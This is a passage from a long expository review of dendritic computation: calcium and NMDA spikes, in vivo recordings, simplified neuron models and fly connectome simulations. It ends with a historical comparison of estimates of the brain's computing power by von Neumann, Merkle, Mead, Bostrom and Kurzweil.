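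In one cell, a 0.3 nA current shaped like a synaptic signal was injected into the dendrite 770 micrometers from the soma. It raised the voltage at the soma by only 1.4 mV, and the cell did not fire. A separate current at the soma produced one spike. When the dendritic current followed the somatic one by 5 milliseconds, the cell fired a burst of spikes. Without the somatic spike, it took four times as much current, 1.2 nA, to produce a similar response in the dendrite.

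The burst depends on a calcium spike:

1. The first spike starts in the axon and travels back up the apical dendrite.
2. It adds to the depolarization from the distant input, and together they bring the upper dendrite to the threshold of its calcium channels.
3. Calcium enters and keeps the dendrite depolarized for much longer than a sodium spike would.
4. Enough current reaches the axon to trigger one or two more spikes.

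Larkum and colleagues found this response in all 27 cells they tested. The dendritic electrode was on average 693 micrometers from the soma. Paired input required, on average, about half the current that dendritic input required alone, and the cell fired 2.2 spikes at about 100 per second. Twenty-one of the cells did not normally fire in bursts when they injected current at the soma.

A backpropagating spike can make it easier or harder for a distant dendritic input to trigger a calcium spike, depending on when the input arrives. In eight cells, the current needed for a calcium spike was lowest when the dendritic input began 5 milliseconds after the somatic current. When the input came 10 to 130 milliseconds after the backpropagating spike, the dendrite needed slightly more current than it would have without that spike.

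Inhibition could block the burst without blocking the first spike. In all five tests, a single spike from one inhibitory neuron abolished the calcium spike, although in an example recording it lowered the voltage by only 0.75 mV in the dendrite and 0.2 mV at the soma. Stronger inhibition could block the calcium spike even when it came up to 400 milliseconds earlier. Larkum and colleagues suggested that the inhibitory synapses opened a leak in the dendrite. This resembles the local veto that Koch, Poggio and Torre had described in theory, but here the inhibition blocked a dendritic spike.

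The experiment contradicts all three assumptions. The dendritic input changed the soma's voltage by only 1.4 mV, which would be unlikely to make a point neuron fire two extra spikes, since it can use only that voltage. The combined response was far larger than the sum of the separate ones. The upper dendrite also had its own threshold, which inhibition could control separately from the axon's.

A network of point neurons could reproduce the basic rule with separate units for the two thresholds, but the axon's unit and the dendrite's unit would have to signal each other, forming a loop. The network would also need to keep track of time, since delays of 5 and 20 milliseconds have opposite effects.

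Larkum and colleagues proposed that the mechanism lets a cell associate information arriving in different layers of the cortex. Many inputs near the surface come from other cortical areas and may carry context, while sensory signals tend to arrive lower down. A burst would mean both had arrived at nearly the same time. The experiments show that the cell can detect this coincidence, but not that the brain uses bursts to signal it.

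### NMDA spikes in thin branches

Most synapses on a pyramidal cell are on branches much thinner than the apical trunk. Even with infrared video, researchers could not record from the finest of these with patch electrodes. In *NMDA spikes in basal dendrites of cortical pyramidal neurons*, Schiller, Major and colleagues (2000) instead activated inputs close to a basal dendrite in a slice while recording the voltage at the soma and imaging calcium in the branch.

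When neighboring inputs were active together, the branch produced a spike. At the soma, the spike raised the voltage by 5.9 mV on average and lasted about 64 milliseconds at half its height. It amplified the somatic response by 226%. The calcium signal stayed in the stretch of dendrite that the inputs had activated. NMDA receptors carried most of the current, and the spike could occur even with sodium and calcium channels blocked.

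Magnesium explains the nonlinearity. At rest, magnesium ions from outside the cell plug the pores of most NMDA receptors, even those that have bound neurotransmitter. Depolarization drives the ions out, so more current flows, which causes more depolarization. For a typical magnesium concentration, a standard formula gives the unblocked fraction *B* at a membrane voltage *V*, in millivolts:

B(V) = 1/(1 + 0.28·e^(−0.062V))

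The unblocked fraction of the NMDA conductance, B(V), is 6% at −65 mV, 23% at −40 mV and 51% at −20 mV. A simple model is a patch of dendrite with only NMDA receptors and a resting leak, where each input would have the same conductance as the leak if it were completely unblocked. With *r* such inputs, the voltage in millivolts settles where V = −65/(1 + r·B(V)).

| Active inputs on the patch | Rise if inputs added linearly | Rise with magnesium block |
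|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 mV | 4.7 mV |
| 2 | 9.4 mV | 12.9 mV |
| 3 | 14.1 mV | 30.8 mV |
| 4 | 18.8 mV | 42.3 mV |
| 8 | 37.6 mV | 54.5 mV |

Three inputs together have more than twice the effect that linear addition predicts. Adding more inputs eventually has little further effect because little driving voltage remains. Stingl and colleagues describe the same S-shaped relationship for inputs close together on a real branch. The patch in the table responds steeply but has no sharp threshold. A real branch also has other receptors that supply the initial depolarization, and channels that can make the response closer to all-or-none.

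The effect depends on the inputs being close together. Three inputs on separate patches would each raise the local voltage by 4.7 mV and would barely relieve one another's magnesium block. An input's position therefore matters even when all the inputs are equally far from the soma, contrary to the point-neuron model's assumption. NMDA spikes also contradict the assumption that inputs add linearly, and they allow individual stretches of dendrite to respond nonlinearly on their own.

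A dendritic spike can involve more than one type of channel, so the names refer to the current that does most of the work. Hu and colleagues give these typical ranges for pyramidal cells:

| Spike | Usual location | Extent | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | throughout the dendritic tree | local, sometimes reaching the soma | milliseconds |
| Calcium | upper apical dendrite | can spread widely and reach the soma | tens to hundreds of milliseconds |
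| NMDA | thin branches | about 30 micrometers | 50 to 100 milliseconds |

Several NMDA spikes in the apical tuft can help start a calcium spike, which can make the axon fire. In that case an input passes through three nonlinear stages before it affects another cell.

### Dendrites that add up

Some experiments were consistent with the point neuron. In 1999, Sydney Cash and Rafael Yuste directly tested whether inputs add linearly in hippocampal pyramidal cells in slices of rat brain. They activated pairs of inputs at many places on the apical and basal dendrites, either by applying the neurotransmitter glutamate with fine pipettes or by stimulating synapses. For most pairs, the joint response at the soma was close to the sum of the separate responses.

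A passive dendrite would have fallen short of that sum, because nearby inputs reduce one another's driving force. Cash and Yuste concluded that voltage-dependent currents boosted the combined signal by roughly the missing amount. A dendrite with active channels can therefore add its inputs linearly, so linear addition in an experiment doesn't prove that the dendrite is passive.

This supports the assumption of linear addition for the inputs that Cash and Yuste tested. It doesn't conflict with the results of Schiller and colleagues, who activated a cluster of inputs strongly enough to start a spike, because the same formula for magnesium block produces both kinds of behavior. If each input in the example were a tenth as strong, one would raise the voltage by 0.39 mV and two by 0.80 mV, which is almost exactly linear. The nonlinearity becomes large only once the inputs have moved the voltage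 by several millivolts.

How often a living neuron behaves like a point neuron therefore depends on how its inputs are distributed. A weighted sum may predict the output well if active synapses are few or widely scattered, but it will not if many neighboring synapses on a branch are active within a short time.

In 2000, Magee and Erik Cook examined whether distant synapses have less influence on firing because their signals weaken along the dendrite. They recorded from the soma and apical dendrite of hippocampal pyramidal cells in rat slices and compared single synaptic events that began at different distances from the soma. The average event measured about 0.2 mV at the soma wherever it began. Distant synapses had larger conductances and produced larger local signals, which compensated for the loss along the dendrite.

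The result supports the assumption that position does not matter, but only for single inputs acting alone, where distance made little difference to the size of the response at the soma. Magee and Cook's measurements do not show whether neighboring synapses cooperate. The scaling could make cooperation easier, since a larger local signal brings a distant branch closer to its threshold.

Other channels compensate for differences in timing. Signals from distant inputs are more spread out in time when they reach the soma, so a series of them should overlap more than a series from nearby inputs. Magee reported in 1999 that HCN channels largely remove this difference in hippocampal cells. As Stingl and colleagues explain, these channels are open at rest and let positive current in. They close when an input raises the voltage, and the loss of their current shortens the signal. The channels are denser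 farther from the soma, where inputs need the most correction. These channels, which the point-neuron model omits, again make the cell behave more like a point neuron.

It was unclear how far these findings applied to other cells. In *Dendrosomatic voltage and charge transfer in rat neocortical pyramidal cells in vitro*, published the same year as Magee and Cook's paper, Ulrich and Stricker (2000) still described the transfer of synaptic signals from dendrite to soma as largely unknown. They studied cells from layer 5 of the cortex, where the apical dendrites differ from those in the hippocampus.

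### Limits of slices from young rats

Almost all of these experiments used slices of rat brain, and many of the rats were only a few weeks old. Age matters because calcium spikes in the apical tuft develop after birth and can reliably drive the axon only in older animals, so Larkum and colleagues used rats 28 to 58 days old. The channel densities and dimensions of rat cells also may not hold for human cells, whose dendrites are longer and have more synapses.

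Slicing cuts many of the axons that would normally reach a cell, so its synapses are much less active than in an intact brain. Ongoing synaptic activity could make dendritic spikes easier to start by keeping the dendrites slightly depolarized, or harder to start because open synaptic channels leak current. Recordings from a slice cannot show which effect is larger.

An electrode also simplifies the input, because current injected at one point can stand in for dozens of synapses that would normally be spread over several branches and active at slightly different times. When Larkum and colleagues stimulated real synapses instead, the pairing produced a full calcium spike in only three of ten cells. In the other seven, the spike was smaller or absent. After partly blocking inhibition, they tested the pairing in three cells, and it worked in all three. Synapses can therefore supply enough current,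 but normal inhibition may often prevent the burst.

Davie and colleagues list further limits of the recording method in their protocol. The narrow pipettes needed for dendrites often have a resistance above 20 megaohms. By Ohm's law, injecting 1 nA through such a pipette shifts the measured voltage by more than 20 mV unless the experimenter corrects for it. Experimenters can avoid this error by injecting current through one electrode and measuring voltage with a second one nearby. Fluid from the pipette also replaces some of the cell's contents, which can disturb the chemical processes involved in learning. Spines, where most excitatory synapses sit, are too small to patch, so these recordings don't measure the voltage there.

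By the end of the decade there was some evidence that dendritic spikes occur in living animals as well as in brain slices. *In vivo dendritic calcium dynamics in deep-layer cortical pyramidal neurons* (1999) reports large calcium signals in the apical dendrites of rats when experimenters moved the rats' whiskers. It also reports complex spikes recorded inside distant dendrites.

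## How the point neuron has fared since 2000

In 2003, Michael Häusser and Bartlett Mel published the review *Dendrites: bug or feature?* Dendrites weaken and delay distant signals. If this is a bug, their channels may correct it, so that all inputs count about equally and the cell works much like a point neuron. The other view is that dendrites are a feature, and branches with their own thresholds are computing elements. Häusser and Michael London took this second view in *Dendritic computation* (2005), arguing that neuroscientists had long underestimated single neurons. A third possibility is that dendritic events matter mainly for learning, by determining which synapses change.

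Experiments on brain slices could not show what dendritic spikes do in a working brain, because in a slice the experimenter chooses which inputs are active. In *Dendritic Spikes in Sensory Perception* (2017), Manita, Miyakawa and colleagues still called the role of these spikes in brain function unknown, and suspected this was because most studies had used tissue in a dish. To find out, researchers had to record from dendrites in living animals and then interfere with the dendrites.

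### Dendritic spikes in the visual cortex

Many neurons in the visual cortex are tuned to orientation, meaning they respond most to edges at a particular angle. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Dendritic spikes enhance stimulus selectivity in cortical neurons in vivo*, attached patch electrodes to dendrites about 2 micrometers thick in the upper layers of mouse visual cortex. The mice, awake or lightly anesthetized, watched stripes drift across a screen in eight orientations. In dendrites more than 75 micrometers from the soma, the stripes set off rapid bursts of sodium spikes on top of a longer depolarization, and the bursts were tuned to orientation.

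Several observations suggested that most of the bursts were generated locally in the dendrites, not by spikes backpropagating from the soma. Spikes came faster in distant dendrites than at or near the soma. Most spikes in the bursts also rose smoothly, whereas a spike that arrives from elsewhere begins with a sharp kink. Smith and colleagues also imaged calcium in the soma to estimate how often the cell fired. A dendritic burst of four or five spikes came with about as much somatic calcium as a single spike at the soma.

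To test whether the dendritic events affected the cell's output, the researchers filled cells with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors from the inside, without affecting the rest of the network. As the drug spread through the dendrites of five cells, the orientation selectivity of their spikes fell from 0.82 to 0.45, on an index where 0 means no preference. In another ten cells, they held the voltage down to prevent dendritic spikes, and the tuning of the voltage at the soma weakened.

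Five cells is a small sample. The drug also blocks all current through NMDA receptors, including current that flows without a dendritic spike. The experiment therefore shows that sharp tuning depends on NMDA receptors, but it is weaker evidence that the tuning depends on dendritic spikes.

*NMDA spikes enhance action potential generation during sensory input* (2014) describes a more selective test, using a blocker that becomes active only where light hits it. NMDA spikes in the apical tufts of upper-layer cells strongly influenced how many action potentials the cells fired, and sensory stimulation made NMDA spikes much more likely. But the NMDA spikes typically occurred in several branches at once, which would be unexpected if each branch were processing its own inputs.

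Another group cut off dendrites with a laser. *Contribution of apical and basal dendrites to orientation encoding in mouse V1* (2019) reports that upper-layer cells in mouse visual cortex kept their orientation tuning after losing the apical tuft, and that losing two basal dendrites shifted their preferred angle only slightly. The tuft result is hard to reconcile with the idea that spikes in the tuft sharpen tuning, but it does not directly contradict the drug experiment, because that drug also reached the basal dendrites.

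The best evidence that dendritic activity affects behavior comes from layer 5. In 2016, Naoya Takahashi, Matthew Larkum and two colleagues trained mice to report when something moved a whisker. Calcium activity in the apical dendrites was related to whether the mice noticed weak movements, and manipulating the dendrites changed how strong a movement had to be for the mice to notice it. The experiment shows that apical dendrites contribute to perception, but not whether they act as several computing elements or as one adjustable amplifier.

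### Recordings from trapped dendrites

Moore, Ravassard and colleagues (2017) reported in *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats* that dendrites fire far more often than somas. They implanted tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires that normally pick up spikes from outside the cells, in the brains of nine rats. In 25 cases among 194 tetrodes, the signal changed overnight from the usual small, brief, negative spikes to positive ones that were about ten times as large and lasted several milliseconds. The researchers concluded that glial cells, the brain's support cells, had grown around the wire tips and sealed in a piece of dendrite. During deep sleep, the positive spikes occurred about 7 times per second, compared with 1.6 for somatic spikes on nearby tetrodes. While the rats explored, their rate was about ten times the somatic rate.

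If these rates are typical, most dendritic spikes never lead to a spike in the axon. But nobody saw the dendrites, and Moore and colleagues call them "putative". The evidence for the seal is indirect: electrical resistance at the tips was more than six times the usual value, and all four wires recorded nearly the same signal. The rates also come from different cells, since a tetrode that had trapped a dendrite could not record the soma of the same neuron. If the trapped dendrites belonged to unusually active cells, the ratio of dendritic to somatic rates would be too high. Moore and colleagues argue against damage because the rates stayed stable, in some recordings for up to four days. But a dendrite squeezed between wires and glia could be more excitable than a free one even if its rate is stable.

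Imaging in mice suggests otherwise. *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons* (Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort, 2019) measured calcium in the soma, trunk and tuft of single cells in awake animals. Most tuft signals spread through the whole tuft and accompanied activity in the soma, and signals became rarer with distance from the soma. Calcium imaging can miss brief sodium spikes, so both results may be right, but the high rates remain an isolated finding from one unusual method.

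### Voltage across the dendritic tree

Until recently, nobody could measure the voltage in a soma and several of its dendrites at once in a living animal. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) did this with a voltage-sensitive fluorescent molecule, in upper-layer cells of the part of mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. In awake mice, they saw 77 backpropagating spikes per minute and only 3.25 brief events per minute that were confined to a single branch. None of these local events led to a spike at the soma.

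Slower voltage changes also tended to occur throughout the apical dendrites. Between branches more than 300 micrometers apart, the voltage correlation was 0.73 under anesthesia and 0.50 in awake mice. Because of noise, even identical voltages would have given correlations of at most 0.94 and 0.85. Dividing by those limits gives true correlations of roughly 0.78 and 0.59. In awake mice, one branch's voltage therefore accounted for about a third of the variance in another's, so the branches were far from isopotential.

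When Wong-Campos and colleagues used light to stimulate a single dendritic branch, the voltage rose mainly in that branch. They infer that voltages in different branches usually change together because the branches receive similar inputs, rather than because current flows freely between them. A cell may therefore be able to act as several units but still behave much like one with its usual inputs.

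These results conflict with those of Smith and colleagues, who found frequent local spikes. The two groups studied different areas of the cortex, and Smith and colleagues inferred the soma's activity from calcium instead of recording its voltage. Calcium can also make branches look more separate than they are, because over a tenth of a second it diffuses about 2 micrometers, while a voltage change spreads about 200.

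Wong-Campos and colleagues recorded only from apical dendrites in the upper layers, in quiet mice that had no task. A puff of air to the whiskers produced a depolarization that lasted about 400 milliseconds. This may have been partly an NMDA spike, but it extended broadly through the apical dendrites.

Dendrites may receive more specific input when an animal is performing a task. In *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*, Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026) imaged synaptic input and calcium together in the tufts of layer 5 cells while mice licked to the left or right on cue. When a dendrite spiked, its synapses had become more active over hundreds of milliseconds, an increase highly specific to that dendrite. Branches would need this kind of input to compute separately. However, the finding is a correlation and doesn't establish how much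 each spike changed the cell's output.

### One nonlinearity for a whole cell

Even if dendrites are active, a point neuron might still predict what the soma does. Since nobody could record all of a living cell's synapses to test this directly, Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, used a detailed compartmental model. It represented an upper-layer cell with more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses. They adjusted the input until voltages in the model's dendrites resembled the recordings of Smith and colleagues, including the long depolarizations. They then tried to predict the voltage at the soma with much simpler models, the simplest of which had this form:

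V(t) = F(Σᵢ (kᵢ ∗ sᵢ)(t))

Here *sᵢ* is the series of spikes arriving at synapse *i*, and *kᵢ* is the fitted response to one spike at that synapse, with its own size and duration. The symbol ∗ means responses to successive spikes add up. *F* is a single curve applied to the total. This is a point neuron because a synapse's position can affect only its own *kᵢ*.

The single unit explained about 90% of the variance in the soma's voltage, even when *F* was a straight line. A model with 23 subunits in six layers, arranged to follow the dendritic tree, explained 91.5%. When Ujfalussy and colleagues varied the input more widely, linear models still explained at least 80%, and extra layers added at most 2 percentage points. For a small cell of the cerebellum, linear addition alone explained 95%. Modelling the branches helped more for a hippocampal pyramidal cell, where one unit explained just over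 90% and a two-layer model with five subunits explained over 95%.

The cell's response to simple input was a poor guide to its response to lifelike input. Ujfalussy and colleagues compared versions of the cell that differed in the strength of their NMDA receptors. When a few neighboring synapses fired in sequence, as in a typical slice experiment, one version summed the inputs supralinearly and another almost linearly. With lifelike input, the two versions had nearly the same voltage.

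NMDA receptors still mattered, since removing them and the other active channels from the detailed model made the fitted responses to excitatory synapses much smaller and shorter. The active dendrites had mainly changed the values of *kᵢ* rather than the form of the equation. This may explain how blocking NMDA receptors can disrupt a cell's tuning even if a weighted sum describes the cell well, because the drug would change the weights.

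A model that explains 90% of the variance in a neuron's voltage can still make errors that affect firing. If the voltage typically strays 4 mV from its average, the unexplained tenth of the variance corresponds to a typical error of about 1.3 mV (4 × √0.1), which can determine whether a cell near its threshold fires. Ujfalussy and colleagues removed the detailed model's spikes before fitting the voltage, and found that additional subunits helped mainly with large depolarizations, which are most likely to cause spikes.

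How complex a model neuron has to be depends partly on what it must predict. A two-layer network can predict the average firing rate of a simulated pyramidal cell, but matching a simulated cell's spikes to the millisecond has taken a deep network. Wybo, Torben-Nielsen and colleagues (2019) calculated that neurons have substantially fewer independent compartments than branches, and that synaptic input can change the number and extent of those compartments. The number of branches is therefore at best an upper limit on how many units a neuron resembles at a given moment.

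Simple models predict a neuron's spikes very well when the input arrives at the soma. Wulfram Gerstner and Richard Naud reported in 2009 that integrate-and-fire models with adjustable thresholds were among the best entries in competitions to predict real neurons' spike times. But the experimenters had injected current into the soma, so the competitions tested spike generation and largely bypassed the dendrites.

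### Adding geometry back to a point neuron

Some modelers have kept the single voltage and corrected the sum. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Dendritic computations captured by an effective point neuron model*, applied an excitatory and an inhibitory transmitter at two places on the dendrite of a hippocampal cell in a slice. The current reaching the soma differed from the sum that a point neuron predicts. The difference was proportional to the product of the two conductances, which leads to a corrected formula:

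I = g_E·(V_E − V) + g_I·(V_I − V) + α·g_E·g_I·(V_E − V)

Here *g_E* and *g_I* are the conductances, and *V_E* and *V_I* are the voltages at which the two currents stop. The coefficient α depends on where the synapses are and when they are active, but not on their strength. Usually α is negative, so the conventional formula underestimates inhibition.

In simulations of a detailed cell, leaving out the correction produced an error of 249% at the peak for one excitatory and one inhibitory input, and 21% for two excitatory inputs. The first figure is probably so high because the two signals partly canceled, so the error was measured against a small response. With the correction, the prediction almost matched the detailed model in both cases. The corrected neuron could also detect the direction of a sequence of inputs and respond differently depending on whether two inputs arrived on the same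 branch or on separate branches.

Li and colleagues call this model a point neuron because it has one voltage, but its response still depends on where each input arrives. The model represents this geometry with a coefficient for each pair of inputs. Their largest test had 15 excitatory and 15 inhibitory inputs, which make 435 pairs. A cell with 30,000 synapses would have about 450 million. Many of these coefficients could be dropped, because an input on a side branch interacted significantly only with others on the same branch. The formula also has no threshold, so it suits moderate inputs better than all-or-none dendritic spikes.

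Another option is a model with a few compartments. *Introducing the Dendrify framework for incorporating dendrites to spiking neural networks* (Pagkalos, Chavlis and Poirazi, 2023) describes software for building such models. The paper's simplified hippocampal cell has a soma and eight dendritic segments, whereas a detailed model may have hundreds of compartments. A simple rule inserts dendritic spikes, much as an integrate-and-fire model inserts spikes at the soma. The modeler has to decide beforehand which dendritic effects to keep.

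### Computing, equalizing or learning

The strong distant synapses and the HCN channels of hippocampal cells support the view that dendrites make inputs count equally. Stingl and colleagues object that this still means judging every input by its effect at the soma, although dendritic spikes process information before it reaches the soma. They recommend caution with integrate-and-fire models. Someone who holds the equalizing view could reply that in Ujfalussy and colleagues' simulations, which included dendritic spikes, a single unit predicted the soma's voltage well.

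Fitch defends one of the strongest versions of the computing view, that each neuron has roughly the processing power of an entire neural network of the 1990s. There is good evidence for this capacity. In human cortex, for example, a single dendrite can compute XOR. But imitating a cell's response to every possible input may take a far larger network than imitating what the cell does in a living brain. Experiments by Wong-Campos and colleagues suggest that upper-layer cells in a resting mouse use little of this capacity. The experiments don't rule out greater use during demanding tasks, in other layers or in human cells, and the results of Gable and colleagues make that plausible.

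Dendritic branches could also be useful even if networks of point neurons can compute the same things. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) compares artificial networks of point neurons with networks of branched neurons that have the same number of weights. A layer of eight point neurons with eight inputs each has 64 weights. A layer of four neurons, each with four branches that receive four inputs, also has 64 weights but sends only four outputs to the next layer instead of eight. In general, *K* branches per neuron reduce the number of neurons by a factor of √K. Axons take up space in a brain and spikes use energy, so these savings might be reason enough to have active branches.

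The case that dendrites matter for learning rests on direct experiments in living animals. In 2014, Frédéric Gambino, Anthony Holtmaat and colleagues strengthened synapses in mouse cortex by moving the whiskers rhythmically. The cells did not fire, so the change did not require a backpropagating spike. It depended on long depolarizations through NMDA receptors. In 2017, Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues showed that hippocampal cells can learn to fire when the animal is at a particular place after a single long burst, of the kind that dendritic calcium signals produce. The burst strengthened inputs that were active up to seconds before or after it, whereas the timing rule of 1997 works over tens of milliseconds.

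Backpropagating spikes may also carry information about changes in firing rate. When Wong-Campos and colleagues made a soma fire steadily, the first spike was half as large as later ones in distant dendrites. Spikes 50 to 100 milliseconds after firing began were about 13% larger than those that followed. Distant synapses would therefore get the strongest signal when a cell has just started to fire faster.

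How a neuron learns and how it computes can depend on each other. Hu and colleagues report that new spines sometimes appear in clusters, and that changes confined to one branch may keep memories from interfering with each other. If learning groups related synapses on one branch, it also creates the conditions for dendritic spikes there. According to their review, modelers still debate in 2026 how finely to divide a neuron, with proposals ranging from whole dendritic regions to single spines.

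If dendrites turned out to matter only for learning, a point neuron could still represent a cell whose synapses no longer change. The modeler would have to find the right weights, by measuring them or in some other way.

### From one cell to a circuit

A model can predict single cells poorly and still reproduce what their circuit does. If a neuron averages the signals of 100 others, and the model's errors in those 100 are independent, the error in the average is only a tenth as large. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the cells share, and dendritic effects could easily cause such errors, since an input strong enough to set off dendritic spikes in one cell will often do so in its neighbors. A model can also predict single cells well and still get the circuit wrong. *Data-driven reduction of dendritic morphologies with preserved dendro-somatic responses* warns that a simplified cell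 may lose the distinction between synapses at different places. If a circuit's wiring relies on that distinction, a network of simplified cells will miss it without any sign that something is wrong.

In 2020, Yazan Billeh, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues at the Allen Institute built two models of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons and identical wiring, one from point neurons and the other from cells with realistic shapes. After tuning, the two performed similarly when judged by the distribution of firing rates. But the dendrites in the detailed model were passive, so the comparison did not test the effect of dendritic spikes.

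The fruit fly offers a harder test, because researchers have mapped the connections of its entire brain. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) describes an early model with 20,089 spiking neurons and about a million synapses, with many of the connections estimated from the neurons' shapes. The researchers compared it with a version with shuffled connections. The original settled into stable activity once synapses could weaken with use, while the shuffled version fell into seizure-like firing. The wiring clearly mattered, but this comparison did not test the model against the behavior of real flies.

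*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) tests point neurons in a model of the fruit fly brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit without dendrites, and the model was not trained on recordings of the fly's brain activity. When its sugar-sensing neurons were activated, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region make motor neurons fire, and experiments that activated neurons with light in living flies confirmed this. The model also identified a circuit for cleaning the antennae.

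These predictions mostly concern which neurons respond when others are strongly active, and that depends heavily on the wiring. The model does less well when activity depends on more than the wiring. Its neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, so inhibition has no effect on a cell at rest. In a real fly, inhibition can quiet neurons that are spontaneously active. The model also omits electrical junctions between cells and neuropeptides, which can change how a circuit behaves over minutes. Some fly neurons don't spike at all but send graded signals. A modeler can fix most of these problems without giving up point neurons. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues used graded point neurons to model the fly's motion-detecting circuits. They knew the wiring but not the properties of individual cells, so they estimated these by training the network to detect motion.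 Its neurons' responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

The CT1 cell, in the same fly visual system, cannot usefully be modeled as a single point neuron. It extends into two regions, with a terminal in each of about 700 repeating columns per region. In 2019, Matthias Meier and Alexander Borst imaged calcium in neighboring terminals and found that each responded to its own small part of the visual field, independently of the others. A model with one unit for CT1 would merge about 1,400 separate signals into one. A modeler can avoid this by giving each terminal its own unit, but could not tell that CT1 needs this from a wiring diagram that lists only which cells connect to which.

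## Estimates of the brain's computing power, 1958 to 2008

John von Neumann was preparing a series of lectures for Yale University that compared the brain's neurons with the vacuum tubes and transistors of the computers he had helped to design. He died of cancer in 1957 before he could finish or deliver them, and Yale published the manuscript in 1958 as *The Computer & the Brain*. In it, he counts the brain's computing elements and gives a reason to doubt that a neuron is only one such element.

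### Neurons as active organs

Von Neumann counted "active organs", components that respond to signals by sending a signal of their own. He assumed that the brain has about 10^10 neurons and that each needs about 15 milliseconds to recover fully after a pulse. Tubes and transistors were 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast, but they used 100 million to a billion times as much space and energy. He therefore concluded that neurons could perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second as artificial components of the same total volume. His figures imply about 7 × 10^11 actions per second for the whole brain (10^10 ÷ 0.015), though he didn't calculate this total himself.

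This count treats each neuron as a single threshold unit, which von Neumann called an idealization. He thought the simplest rule for a cell with many synapses would be to fire when enough of them are active at once. But some combinations of pulses might also make the cell fire "by virtue of the spatial relations of the synapses to which they arrive." For example, they might have to cover particular regions of the cell body or dendrites. He described dendrites, which his 1945 report on the EDVAC had left out, as essentially small axons that carry pulses to the cell body.

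If position matters, he wrote, the count "must presumably be a count of synapses rather than of nerve cells". He expected this to raise the number of active organs by a factor of 10 to 100, bringing the implied total to between 7 × 10^12 and 7 × 10^13. With 5,000 synapses per neuron, the same rule would multiply the count by 5,000. He also allowed that the complications might play no useful role.

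Von Neumann made a separate estimate of the brain's memory. He assumed that each of the 10^10 neurons takes in 14 bits per second and that nothing is ever erased. Over 60 years, or about 2 × 10^9 seconds, that comes to 2.8 × 10^20 bits. Carlsmith lists the total input rate, about 10^11 bits per second, among published estimates of the brain's computing power, but von Neumann used it only to estimate memory. In a foreword to the 2012 edition, the inventor Ray Kurzweil rejects the result because people remember only a tiny fraction of what they experience.

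### Synapses times firing rate

Later authors usually started with synapses and multiplied three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989) multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 "synapse operations" per second. The chip designer Carver Mead (1990) used the same firing rate in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* and got the same total. Mead wanted to show how little energy the brain uses. It runs on a few watts, whereas the best digital technology he could foresee would need about a billionth of a joule per operation, or 10 megawatts for 10^16 operations per second.

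In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

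The last column of the table recalculates each total with 5 × 10^14 synapses and 10 signals per second, but keeps each author's number of operations per signal.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second | Operations per signal | Original total | Total with the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 5 × 10^15 |
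| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^15 |

With the same inputs, three of the four totals are identical, and Bostrom's is higher only because he counted five bits per signal. Bits measure information, and a computer can add two five-bit numbers in one operation, so it is unclear why five bits should count as five operations.

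Kurzweil assumed a tenth as many synapses as Merkle but 20 times as many signals at each, so his original total is only twice Merkle's. His figure of 200 signals per second looks like a maximum rather than an average, because he later justified it by saying that a connection takes five milliseconds to reset. Carlsmith, who prefers an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, points out that estimates of this kind depend on the same assumption. If one operation per signal is wrong, it is wrong in all of them, however closely the totals match.

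Bostrom's later article *When Machines Outsmart Humans* gives 10^14 to 10^17 instructions per second as the range of typical estimates. The upper end is his own figure from 1998, and the lower end matches an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that Bostrom had also used that year. A reader could easily mistake the range for a survey of many independent results.

The estimates also differ in what they count as an operation. Mead called the brain's operations "complex" and wrote that a synapse computes a nonlinear function of the voltages on its two sides. He thought a few well-connected transistors could imitate it, although a digital computer switched about 10,000 transistors to perform one operation. Von Neumann had noticed that neurons are less precise than computers. They transmit numbers as pulse frequencies, which he thought were accurate to only two or three decimal digits, while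 the computers of his time worked with ten or twelve. A synaptic event may therefore be worth more or less than one FLOP, and we can't determine which by multiplying by the number of synapses.

### An energy limit

Merkle's main argument did not depend on the number of synapses. A fatty sheath insulates many of the brain's axons, with gaps about a millimeter apart, and a spike jumps from one gap to the next. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which the cell then has to recharge. Merkle estimated the capacitance *C* of this stretch at 9 × 10^−13 farads and the voltage *V* across it at 0.11 volts:

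E = ½·C·V² ≈ 5 × 10^−15 joules

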